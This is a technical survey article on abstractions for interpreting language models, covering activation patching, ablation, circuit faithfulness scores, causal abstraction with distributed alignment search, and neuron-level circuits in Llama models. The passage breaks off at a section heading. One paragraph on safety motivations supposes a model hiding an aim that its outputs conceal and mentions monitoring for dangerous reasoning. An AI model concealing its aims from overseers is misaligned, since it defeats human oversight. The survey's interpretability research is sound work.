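# Abstractions for interpreting large language models: keeping explanations faithful and workable at scale

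## Why language models need abstractions, and what is asked of them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The people who build a model choose how it learns but not which procedures it ends up with, and they usually don't know what those procedures are. Interpretability researchers try to identify them. Those in the field's mechanistic branch examine the weights and the numbers the network computes while it processes a text.

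Researchers in this branch can read and change any of those numbers, but there are too many for a person to make sense of. They therefore work with an abstraction, a simpler description of the network that merges or drops low-level detail. They disagree about which abstraction to use, and following that disagreement requires knowing roughly how the networks are built.

### The parts of a transformer

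Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Any number or vector it computes along the way is called an activation.

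At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream after that layer's attention adds its output. Because each step only adds, the final vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and every component's output. This is why it makes sense to ask how much a single component contributed to an answer.

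Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights only to that position and earlier ones, then brings in a weighted mix of information from them. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied closely, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in all.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on one position at a time. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, which expands the vector h into a much longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each entry, and compresses the result back to the original size. The entries of the long vector are the neurons. σ acts on each neuron separately, which is some reason to treat neurons as meaningful units. The residual stream has no comparable preferred axes.

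After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then rescales the logits into probabilities. Each run yields one new token, so to write a sentence, the system appends that token to the text and runs the model again.

### A complete account that explains nothing

A language model's weights and architecture together give a complete causal account of it. With enough computing power, anyone can use them to calculate exactly what the model will do with a given prompt, and what it would have done if some internal number had been different. No explanation in the field is as accurate. But even GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, and a person who read them all would still not know why the model writes "Mary" in one place and "John" in another.

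Even a small network can be hard to understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. People would solve the task with simple carries, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers recognised only in retrospect. They had the weights all along but lacked the terms to describe them. The paper defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal, an ability that the weights alone do not provide.

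An abstraction might. The statement "this head copies whichever name it attends to" stands in for four matrices that hold nearly 200,000 numbers between them in GPT-2 small. Researchers ask four things of such a statement:

- Faithfulness: it should predict what the network does, including when someone changes the network's internals.
- Readability: a person should be able to follow it and use it.
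- Coverage: it should account for a good share of the model's computation, inputs or behaviours.
- Tractable cost: the computing and the human labour behind it should be affordable on the models that people actually use.

Barez and colleagues propose a similar list of criteria for judging methods. It divides faithfulness into finer parts and adds stability, which requires a finding to hold when the random seed changes or the prompt is paraphrased. They also complain that researchers often show how understandable their explanations are but pay less attention to whether they are faithful, which rewards persuasive explanations.

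*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022), a well-known early result, meets three of the demands but fails on coverage. It explains how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It traces the answer, "Mary", to 26 attention heads that carry out a three-step procedure: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. One group of heads detects that "John" has appeared before, a second steers attention away from "John", and a third copies the remaining name to the output. This explanation is easy to follow. It is also reasonably faithful, since the 26 heads perform most of the task by themselves, although they fail the paper's hardest tests. Finding it took a modest amount of work, at least for a model of this size. But the explanation covers only sentences built from 15 templates, and not the rest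 of what GPT-2 small does. Even for those sentences, it leaves out the MLP layers, although the model cannot do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

### Patching and ablation

To test faithfulness, researchers change something inside the network and check whether the explanation predicted the result. The main technique is patching, and the standard example uses three runs of the model. In the first, the researcher gives the model "The Eiffel Tower is in", gets "Paris", and saves the activations. In the second, the prompt "The Colosseum is in" produces "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher overwrites one activation, such as the residual stream at one layer and one position, with the value saved from the Eiffel Tower run. The model then computes everything after that point as usual. If the answer changes to "Paris", the activation carried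 enough information to switch it, and if it stays "Rome", the information was somewhere else.

Lincroft and colleagues show that copying the layer-20 state at the token "Tower" into a Colosseum run changes the answer from Rome to Paris. A single patch like this on one pair of prompts proves little about the model in general, so researchers repeat the test across layers, positions and many pairs of prompts.

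They also need a way to measure a partial shift. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". It registers small effects and reveals components that push against the right answer. Probabilities are less suitable because they exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains.

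The direction of the patch matters too. Moving an activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run tests whether it is sufficient to restore "Paris", while the reverse patch tests whether the original activation was necessary for that answer. The two tests can give different results when two heads supply the same information. Restoring either head may bring back "Paris", but corrupting only one may change nothing because the other still supplies the information.

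Ablation removes a unit's contribution. The crudest version sets its activation to zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later parts of the network may rely on the unit's usual level. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way and switched to mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over some set of texts. For the Mary and John sentence, they averaged over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. The ablated head could then still signal that a name belonged in the gap, but not which one. They didn't average over the original sentences because one name occurs twice in each, and the average would have preserved that clue. One can also insert the unit's value from another input, which makes ablation a kind of patching.

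### Scoring a circuit

The 26 heads are an example of a circuit, a subset of a model's units and connections that researchers credit with a given behaviour. The usual score for a circuit's faithfulness follows Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The letter m stands for a measure of behaviour, such as the average logit difference over a set of prompts. M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, and ∅ is the model with every unit ablated.

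*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same score on prompts such as "The parents", where the model should prefer "are" to "is". Suppose, for illustration, that the logit difference is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 when everything is ablated, and 3.3 when only the circuit is left. The score is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80 per cent of the effect. Subtracting 0.5 avoids crediting the circuit for some general information about the task that a mean-ablated model keeps.

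Published scores vary a great deal. Marks and colleagues identified a circuit for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with a distant subject. They kept it to 86 nodes so that people could label each one, and the resulting account is easy to follow. Some units detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the clause in between, and others promote the matching verb form. But the circuit's score is 0.21, because keeping it small enough to read left out about four fifths of the effect.

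A circuit can also fail by scoring above the target of 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) covers garden-path sentences, which lead readers into a wrong first parse, and reports a score of 0.20 for a circuit on one type and 3.48 for a circuit on another. The second circuit produced more than three times the full model's logit difference. This can happen when a circuit omits components that reduce this difference, like the heads that Wang and colleagues found lowering the correct name's logit.

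Smaller circuits tend to score lower, as *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) points out, so a score means little without the circuit's size. Researchers often plot score against size and report the area under the curve. Even a score of 1 does not show that the intact model depends on the circuit. According to *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), researchers must test that separately by disabling the circuit itself and checking whether the behaviour disappears. Miller and colleagues found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) that the score also depends partly on the type of ablation.

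### Why many researchers left neurons behind

Researchers still have to choose which units make up a circuit. Much early work examined individual neurons, which seem like the obvious choice, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. For example, a neuron that is active for both legal citations and cake recipes has no short, accurate label.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Two neurons define a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles. Three directions fit if they stand 120 degrees apart, but each then interferes with the other two, and each neuron takes part in more than one. If the concepts they represent seldom occur together, the interference does little harm, and the network can store one more concept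 than it has neurons. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than there are neurons. On this view, the natural unit is a direction in activation space, usually called a feature, and researchers need a way to find these directions. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains unproven in large models and that polysemantic neurons can have other causes. Arora and colleagues dispute that neurons are such poor units.

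The model's other built-in parts have similar problems. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads are also polysemantic, and that some representations appear to spread over several layers.

### The problem in two questions

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, describe choosing units as perhaps the most critical challenge for interpretability. They argue that researchers make the work tractable by assuming that a model reasons in a certain way, and that this assumption often turns out to be doubtful. Early methods approximated a network near one input with a linear function, but later work proved that popular methods of this kind can do no better than random guessing at inferring the model's behaviour. Researchers studying single neurons assumed that neurons specialise. Those studying circuits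 assume that a network contains a separable subnetwork for each task, which may or may not be true.

From this they draw two questions. How can researchers discover abstractions already present in a network? And how can they design training so that a network uses abstractions people already know? Discovery depends on the network containing fairly tidy abstractions. Designing the training avoids that assumption, but it does not help with models already trained by ordinary means.

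Safety researchers care about the answers because behavioural tests have limits. A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability but, as Barez and colleagues point out, cannot show that the capability is absent. Tests also cannot reliably expose an aim that the model's outputs conceal. Sharkey and colleagues hope that knowledge of mechanisms will let people monitor models for signs of dangerous reasoning, edit them, and predict how they will act in new situations. A bad abstraction could do harm by creating false confidence. Narrow coverage is also dangerous, because an auditor with a faithful account of a tenth of a model's computation has no grounds for calling the rest harmless.

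Current proposals start from quite different units. Some researchers write down a high-level algorithm, such as the three-step rule for names, and test whether parts of the network act as its variables. The formal theory of this approach is called causal abstraction. Others defend neurons, which are already in the model and need no further training. Many train a second model to re-express activations as features, and often build a replacement model, a copy of the network in which this more readable approximation replaces some of the original parts. Others look for units in the weights, either by splitting a trained network's weights into simpler pieces or by training networks in which most weights are zero. Some use language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences. Still others doubt that any one abstraction is right and would choose whichever serves the task.

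## High-level algorithms tested against the network

Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and their colleagues apply causal abstraction to neural networks. They treat an explanation as a small causal model and consider it faithful if changing one of its variables has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) compares the project with cognitive science. A scientist can describe a mind by its biochemistry or its outward behaviour, but can also look between these levels for the steps that turn an input into a response.

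### Forerunners

Scientists used simple causal models of complicated systems long before language models existed. A litre of gas holds about 10²² molecules, yet an engineer can reason about heating it using only temperature and pressure. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) argued that a simple model can legitimately stand in for a detailed one only if the two agree about the effects of interventions. One can compute an intervention's result in the detailed model and then translate that result into the simple model's variables, or translate the intervention first and compute its result in the simple model. If both methods give the same result for every permitted intervention, the simple model is an "exact transformation" of the detailed one.

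One example of a failed abstraction comes from medicine. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and ran trials of diets that changed it. Some trials found that raising it made heart disease more likely, and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can increase the total by the same amount but have opposite effects, so no model with total cholesterol as its only variable can predict what raising it will do.

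Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, objected that this definition still accepted pairs of models that differ in important ways, because a well-chosen probability distribution or a convenient rule for translating interventions could hide the differences. They proposed a series of stricter definitions in which the translation of states also determines the translation of interventions. The strictest, constructive abstraction, sorts the detailed model's variables into separate groups and turns each group into one variable of the simpler model. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats it as the central notion in the field and as particularly useful for AI models.

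Beckers and Halpern also show why the choice of allowed interventions matters. In one example, 99 voters may see two advertisements, and a simpler model replaces the voters with the vote totals of three groups of 33. This model can predict the effect of running an advertisement, but it cannot represent forcing voter 3 to vote yes, because that does not fix the group's total.

### Causal models and alignments

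A causal model has variables, a range of possible values for each variable, and a mechanism for each, which is a function that computes its value from the other variables. An intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant. In the model "S = a + b, output = S + c", for example, setting S to 9 keeps it at 9 whatever a and b are. A neural network is also a causal model, with activations as its variables and mechanisms that depend on its weights. Because the algorithm and the network are both causal models, one can compare them directly.

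An alignment connects the two. It assigns each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables, along with a function that translates the group's values into values of the high-level variable. Low-level variables with no high-level counterpart go into a leftover group. Write L for the network, H for the algorithm, τ for the translation of states and ω for the translation of interventions. H is a constructive abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that has a high-level counterpart,

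τ(L_i) = H_ω(i)

Here L_i is the network's state after the intervention, and feeding in an input counts as intervening on the input variables. This is the two-routes condition with a fixed grouping of the variables.

Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment breaks down into three operations: dropping variables and linking their inputs directly to whatever they fed, merging several variables into one, and merging values so that many settings of a variable count as the same.

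They demonstrate all three on a small network whose weights they set by hand. Given four shapes, the network must decide whether the shapes match in both the first pair and the second pair, or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the first two shapes, then the last two, and then the two answers. In the network's first hidden layer, four neurons encode the difference between the first two shapes and four others encode the difference between the last two. To get from the network to the algorithm, one drops the later hidden neurons, merges each set of four into a single variable, and merges that variable's continuous values into "same" and "different". With three possible shapes there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs, so there are 81² = 6,561 ways to carry a value from one input's run into another's. The network and the algorithm agree on all of them.

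### A swap worked by hand

Most settings of a real network's neurons never occur on any input and correspond to nothing in the algorithm. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, therefore use only values that do occur. In their interchange intervention, the researcher runs a base input but sets some variables to the values they take on a second input, the source. In the network, this is ordinary patching. The researcher also makes the same swap in the algorithm and uses its output to predict the network's.

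Suppose a network adds three numbers, a + b + c, and the hypothesis is that it computes a + b first and stores the result at a particular location. The base input is (1, 2, 3), which sums to 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 7), which sums to 16. In the hypothesized algorithm, replacing the base run's a + b with the source run's value, 4 + 5 = 9, changes the answer to 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher makes the corresponding change in the network by copying the activations at the suspected location from the source run into the base run. An output of 12 supports the hypothesis. If the location holds b + c instead, the copied value is 5 + 7 = 12, the network adds the base's a, and the output is 13.

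| What the location holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| c | 1 + 2 + 7 = 10 |
| a + b | (4 + 5) + 3 = 12 |
| b + c | 1 + (5 + 7) = 13 |
| a + c | (4 + 7) + 2 = 13 |
| The whole sum | 16 |

An output of 13 leaves two possibilities open. A different source, (4, 6, 8), separates all three orders of adding, giving 13 for a + b, 15 for b + c and 14 for a + c. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with the source (4, 5, 6), which cannot separate the orders because all three give 12. Their actual criterion is safer because it requires the network and the algorithm to agree on every pair of inputs.

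A location can meet even that criterion without holding the sum. If it stores a and b separately, copying both also gives 12, and the match persists for every pair of inputs. To rule this out, the researcher has to check whether some part of the location carries a alone.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If the outputs match on 870 of 1,000 swaps, IIA is 0.87. When base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is ordinary accuracy on the task. A score also needs a baseline, because on a yes-or-no task even a useless alignment will match about half the time.

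The 2021 paper contrasts this test with two older tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some quantity off the activations, and it can succeed even when the network never uses that quantity. Attribution methods do measure causal influence, but they give each location a single number, which does not show what information the location holds. Geiger and colleagues tried their own method on a hard set of logic problems in English. A model based on BERT, an early Google language model, solved 88 per cent of them, and its internals partly matched a tree-shaped logical algorithm. A simpler network solved 46 per cent and showed no such match.

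### Variables spread across neurons

The 2021 method aligns each variable with a whole group of neurons and tries one group after another. It can miss variables that the network spreads across neurons it also uses for something else. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network small enough to check by hand. It computes "p and q", with true coded as 1 and false as 0:

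h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs true if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. One hypothesis is that neuron h₁ stores p and neuron h₂ stores q. To test it, we replace the value of p in the base input (false, true) with its value in the source input (true, true). The algorithm then predicts true. In the network, h₁ changes from −0.34 to 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94. The sum is 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the output is false and the hypothesis fails.

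But the network does store p and q separately, along axes rotated 20 degrees from its neuron axes. If we rotate the hidden vector back by 20 degrees, its two coordinates are exactly p and q. If we then swap the first coordinate and rotate the vector forward again, the neurons' values are 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the output is true, as predicted.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such rotations by training:

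1. The researcher chooses a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions, k, for the variable.
2. The network processes a base and a source input, and the researcher records its activation vectors at that place, h_b and h_s.
3. A matrix R with k perpendicular rows of length one picks out a k-dimensional subspace. The researcher swaps only that part of the vector: h′ = h_b + Rᵀ(R h_s − R h_b). Everything outside the subspace keeps its base value.
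4. The network finishes the run from h′ and produces an output.
5. The algorithm undergoes the same swap, and its answer becomes the training target.
6. Gradient descent adjusts R to bring the network's output closer to that target. The network and the algorithm stay frozen.

The researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) over many pairs of inputs, ideally pairs not used in training. Training doesn't change the network's weights, so it can only find structure that is already there, though a large network may contain much accidental structure.

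Geiger and colleagues trained small networks on the four-object matching task and tested the obvious algorithm against them. DAS found alignments with an IIA of up to 1.00, while the best search over groups of neurons reached 0.60. A rival algorithm that only stores the first object scored about 0.5, which is chance. They then tested whether part of the subspace for "the first pair matches" just recorded the first object. The IIA was 0.51, near chance, so these networks had computed the relation itself.

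Their second experiment had a different outcome. It used a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, where the two sentences differ in a single word, such as "taxi" in the first and "car" in the second. The proposed algorithm checks whether the first word implies the second and reverses the answer if the sentence contains a negation. IIA in layer 9 was a perfect 1.00. But the subspace that seemed to hold "the first word implies the second" split almost perfectly (0.97 to 0.98) into parts that held the identities of the words. BERT stored the two words separately at that layer, like the unadded a and b above, so the perfect score alone would have led to reporting a variable that was not there.

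In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it could add any three numbers a, b and c from 1 to 10, then used DAS to look for each partial sum at each layer. They could find each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In between, a + b fitted better than b + c or a + c, probably because tokens can't attend to later ones, so the model can combine a and b before it reaches c.

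None of the partial sums fitted perfectly in those middle layers, though. Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the model holds different quantities for different inputs, and then combined several causal models into one. The hypothesis that a single variable holds the entire sum scored perfectly in every layer, but it was the least informative of those they tried about how GPT-2 adds. A subspace that carries all three numbers is enough to pass the test, so the hypothesis scored perfectly even in the early layers, where the model has not yet added anything.

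### Boundless DAS and the Alpaca experiment

DAS still requires the researcher to choose k. For a vector of 1,024 numbers, one would in principle have to train a separate rotation for each size from 1 to 1,024. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made the size something that training could adjust. Their method, Boundless DAS, rotates the whole vector and places movable boundaries, b₁ and b₂, among the rotated coordinates. Coordinate number k gets the weight

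m_k = sigmoid((k − b₁)/T) × sigmoid((b₂ − k)/T)

This weight is close to 1 between the boundaries and close to 0 outside them. The swap takes that fraction of the coordinate from the source run and the rest from the base run. At the start, T is large, so the boundaries are blurred and gradient descent can move them. As T falls, the weights approach 0 or 1, and the swap becomes an ordinary subspace swap. If the method finds no causal role at the chosen place, the space between the boundaries usually shrinks to zero.

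Wu and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, whereas earlier work of this kind had used small models trained for one task. Alpaca is far weaker than current models, but the experiment shows the complete procedure on a model that nobody had trained for the purpose. When looking for a task, they tried mathematics, logic and code on several models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, but they mostly struggled to find multi-step problems that the models could solve.

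Researchers tested Alpaca on a price game. The model is given two prices and an amount, and must answer yes only if the amount lies between the prices. Alpaca got 85 per cent right. The researchers wrote four algorithms that would each solve the game perfectly, and searched for each algorithm's variables in seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, at the token positions from the amount to the end of the prompt.

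| Algorithm | Intermediate variables | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the amount above the lower price? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Is it above the lower price? Is it below the upper one? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | The mid-point between the prices | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The pair of prices | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

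One example shows how strict a test a swap can be. The base prices are 2.50 and 7.50, and the amount is 1.50, which is too low, so the answer is no. The source prices are 3.50 and 8.50, and the answer is also no because the amount, 9.50, is too high. But the source amount is above its lower price. Copying that fact into the base run makes the left-boundary algorithm predict yes, since 1.50 is also below 7.50. A network that carried forward only its final answer would have no "yes" to copy from either run.

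The two boundary algorithms scored much higher than the other two. Their scores were high around layer 10 at tokens shortly after the amount, dropped over the next few tokens, and rose again at the last token. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca finishes the boundary checks early and later copies the results to where it produces its answer. Each variable took up only 5 to 10 per cent of the vector.

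They then changed the prompts to test whether the alignment depended on the particular training examples. A rotation learned with the prices 5.49 and 8.49 scored 0.94, and 0.95 when reused unchanged for 2.51 and 5.51. The score was 0.83 when they added irrelevant sentences to the start of the prompt, and the same when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". On 1,000 examples that Alpaca got wrong, the highest IIA was still 0.71, which suggests that it was using the same procedure and narrowly failing.

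The robustness checks proved essential when Wu and colleagues ran the search on a network with the same design but random weights, which could not play the game. Some alignments reached an IIA of 0.69, where always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.66. The scores fell to zero once they applied the checks. Theorists have since proved that an unrestricted alignment map can fit almost any algorithm to almost any network, so the test is informative partly because it restricts the map to rotations.

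The experiment did not single out one algorithm, because "left and right boundary" and its coarser version, "left boundary", both passed. The coarser one scored slightly higher, perhaps because aligning two variables at once is harder. A low score would not have proved that a variable was missing either, because the network might store it in a strongly non-linear way that no rotation can isolate.

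### Larger models and recent uses

Wu and colleagues calculated that their method would also work on Bloom, a model with 176 billion parameters. The rotation matrix for one token position would have 205 million entries, compared with 16.8 million for Alpaca. But rotating ten positions together would have required a matrix with 1.6 billion entries even for Alpaca, which was too many to train on the GPUs they had.

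More recent work has moved towards abilities that models learn in ordinary training. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses causal models to study how Llama, Meta's family of open models, reasons about cyclic concepts such as months, which repeat in a fixed order. It finds that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition rather than the clock arithmetic one might expect, in which the count starts again after twelve. A behavioural test would have trouble telling the two methods apart, because both give the right month.

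In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) study factual recall and entity binding, which is how a model tracks which attribute belongs to which thing in a text. In both cases they start from existing alignments that were clearly better than chance but far from perfect. Such results are common on natural tasks, and a score such as 0.78 is hard to interpret because the algorithm might be roughly right everywhere, or exactly right for some inputs and wrong for the rest.

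### What the approach offers

This method tests unusually explicit claims, which imply many more predictions than a neuron label such as "responds to prices" does. For example, the claim "The model checks whether the amount is above the lower price, and stores the result in this subspace at layer 10" implies a prediction for every pair of inputs, and a single failed swap counts against it.

Researchers can also choose how detailed the algorithm is, from a single yes-or-no variable to dozens of steps, and the test stays the same. Geiger and colleagues show that patching, ablation, circuit analysis and learned features all fit into the same theory. On this view, causal abstraction mainly provides a standard for testing claims about the other units, rather than competing with them. Its limitation is that researchers must write down an algorithm before they can test anything.

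### Someone has to guess the algorithm

The main objection to this approach is that researchers must propose what the network computes before they can search for where it does so. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this "what-then-where". DAS automates much of the search, but researchers must still come up with the hypothesis themselves. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only the causal models they thought of.

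It was easy to list four candidate algorithms for the price game, but few people would have listed the Fourier method that the modular-addition network learned. They would more likely have tested a familiar algorithm, got a middling score, and learned little about what to try next. Nobody has a complete algorithm to propose for most uses of language models, such as summarising a report or fixing a bug.

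Geiger and colleagues replied in 2021 that linguistics and cognitive science already offer many candidate algorithms. These help with tasks those fields have studied, if the network solves them in a way people have thought of. Researchers can also choose an algorithm first and train a new network to follow it, as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) proposes.

Li and colleagues answer this more directly by using the failures of a bad guess to build a better one. They trained GPT-2 small to evaluate the logical formula (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, where each o is a simple comparison between tokens. The model reached 99.7 per cent accuracy. They then pretended to know nothing about the intermediate steps and looked for a single variable, the final answer. At one location in layer 7, DAS gave an IIA of about 0.78.

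To explain that number, they treated each input as a point, joined two points if swaps between them worked in both directions, and looked for a large cluster in which at least 98 per cent of the pairs were joined. In nearly all the inputs in that cluster, "o₁ and o₂" was false. For those inputs the formula reduces to o₃, so a location that tracks only o₃ looks as if it holds the final answer. In most of the inputs outside the cluster, "o₁ and o₂" was true. This suggested that the algorithm was missing a variable for "o₁ and o₂". They added it and found a near-perfect alignment for it elsewhere in the model. They then repeated the procedure on a weaker, earlier signal, which revealed o₁ and completed their recovery of the formula.

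This is real progress on the objection, since an imperfect score now helps identify what to add. But the researchers knew the formula from the start. To describe what separated the clusters, they trained one classifier on the truth values of o₁, o₂ and o₃, terms that someone investigating an unfamiliar behaviour would not have. A second classifier used features learned from the model's own activations and gave largely the same results, so the division was not an artefact of those terms. However, a person would still have to work out what such features mean before writing them into an algorithm.

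Language models might take over some of that work. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents InterpAgent, a system of AI agents that proposes an explanation of a feature, designs and runs tests of it, and revises it based on the results. The system records every step so that people can check it. So far its hypotheses concern what single features represent, and its causal tests change one feature at a time. A proposed algorithm also has to specify how features combine in a computation, and the paper leaves the harder job of tracing this to future work.

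## Neurons as the units of explanation

Researchers have to think of a high-level algorithm before they can test it, but neurons are already in the network. Still, for several years most researchers considered neurons too polysemantic to use. In 2026, researchers at the non-profit laboratory Transluce, the interpretability company Goodfire and Anthropic's fellowship programme published evidence that this view was too pessimistic, at least for modern models.

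### The two poles of a gated neuron

In the simple MLP described earlier, each neuron applies a function σ to a single number. Llama, Qwen and many other current models use a gated design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron reads the residual stream twice. If x is the vector that reaches the MLP, the neuron's activation is

a = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

The neuron then adds a × w_out to the residual stream. Training fixes the three vectors w_gate, w_up and w_out, so only the number a changes from one token to the next.

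SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero, so the first factor acts as a gate. The second factor, the up-projection value, can have either sign. Suppose the gate value is 3, which SiLU turns into 2.86. Up values of 2 and −2 then give activations of about 5.7 and −5.7. If the gate value is −3, SiLU returns −0.14, and the same up values give activations of only about −0.3 and 0.3.

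When its gate is open, a neuron can respond strongly in two ways, which push the residual stream in opposite directions and can occur on quite different texts. Researchers call each response a pole and interpret the two poles separately, because a single label would have to cover texts that may have nothing in common.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues suspected that neurons had a bad reputation partly because earlier work had compared them unfairly with the features of sparse autoencoders, second networks trained to re-express activations. The "neurons" in those comparisons were usually entries of the MLP's compressed output, which has no more preferred axes than the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used the activations just before the compression. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, this change alone made circuits about 100 times smaller.

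They also changed how they picked the neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, about 459,000 in all, and a circuit counts the same neuron at two token positions as two units. Ablating each in turn would take too long, so researchers estimate its effect from gradients. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between two inputs, which is slow and can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used a rule called RelP, which needs only one backward pass:

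1. The researcher runs the model on a sentence such as "The parents" and on its counterpart, "The parent".
2. When computing gradients, the researcher freezes the attention weights, the scaling factor in each normalisation step and the curved part of SiLU at their values for the first sentence. Apart from the products inside gated neurons, the model is then linear.
3. At each product, the researcher halves the gradient. If factors of 3 and 4 give 12, ordinary gradients credit each factor with 12, or 24 in total. Halving gives each one 6, and the credits add up correctly.
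4. A neuron's score is the difference in its activation between the two sentences, multiplied by the gradient of the logit difference.
5. The researcher keeps the highest-scoring neurons and mean-ablates the others in the original model.

The frozen model only selects the neurons. The final test uses the real model, so a poor approximation would produce a poor circuit but wouldn't inflate its score.

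For each of four sentence patterns, Arora and colleagues selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. Circuits of sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller for the same faithfulness. This result depends on the better attribution rule, since features did somewhat better than neurons with integrated gradients. Results on two of Google's Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion. The comparison used ready-made autoencoders, so it does not establish how neurons compare with every kind of learned feature.

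In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues looked for steps of reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions such as naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer this, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. For the Dallas question, they used RelP to pick out 257 neurons. They chose 23 whose existing automatic descriptions were particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the groups, this changed the model's top answer in the way the group's label implied. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing the "state" group did not change the top answer.

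Changing the activation of the strongest neuron in the "say a capital" group could alone switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. The neuron's description concerns the word "is" in sentences about state capitals, and only its negative pole matters here.

So at least some neurons have roles that people can name and confirm with a test. But the six groups leave out 234 of the 257 neurons, and the researchers had already excluded 12 others by hand. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

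### How many neurons have one main job

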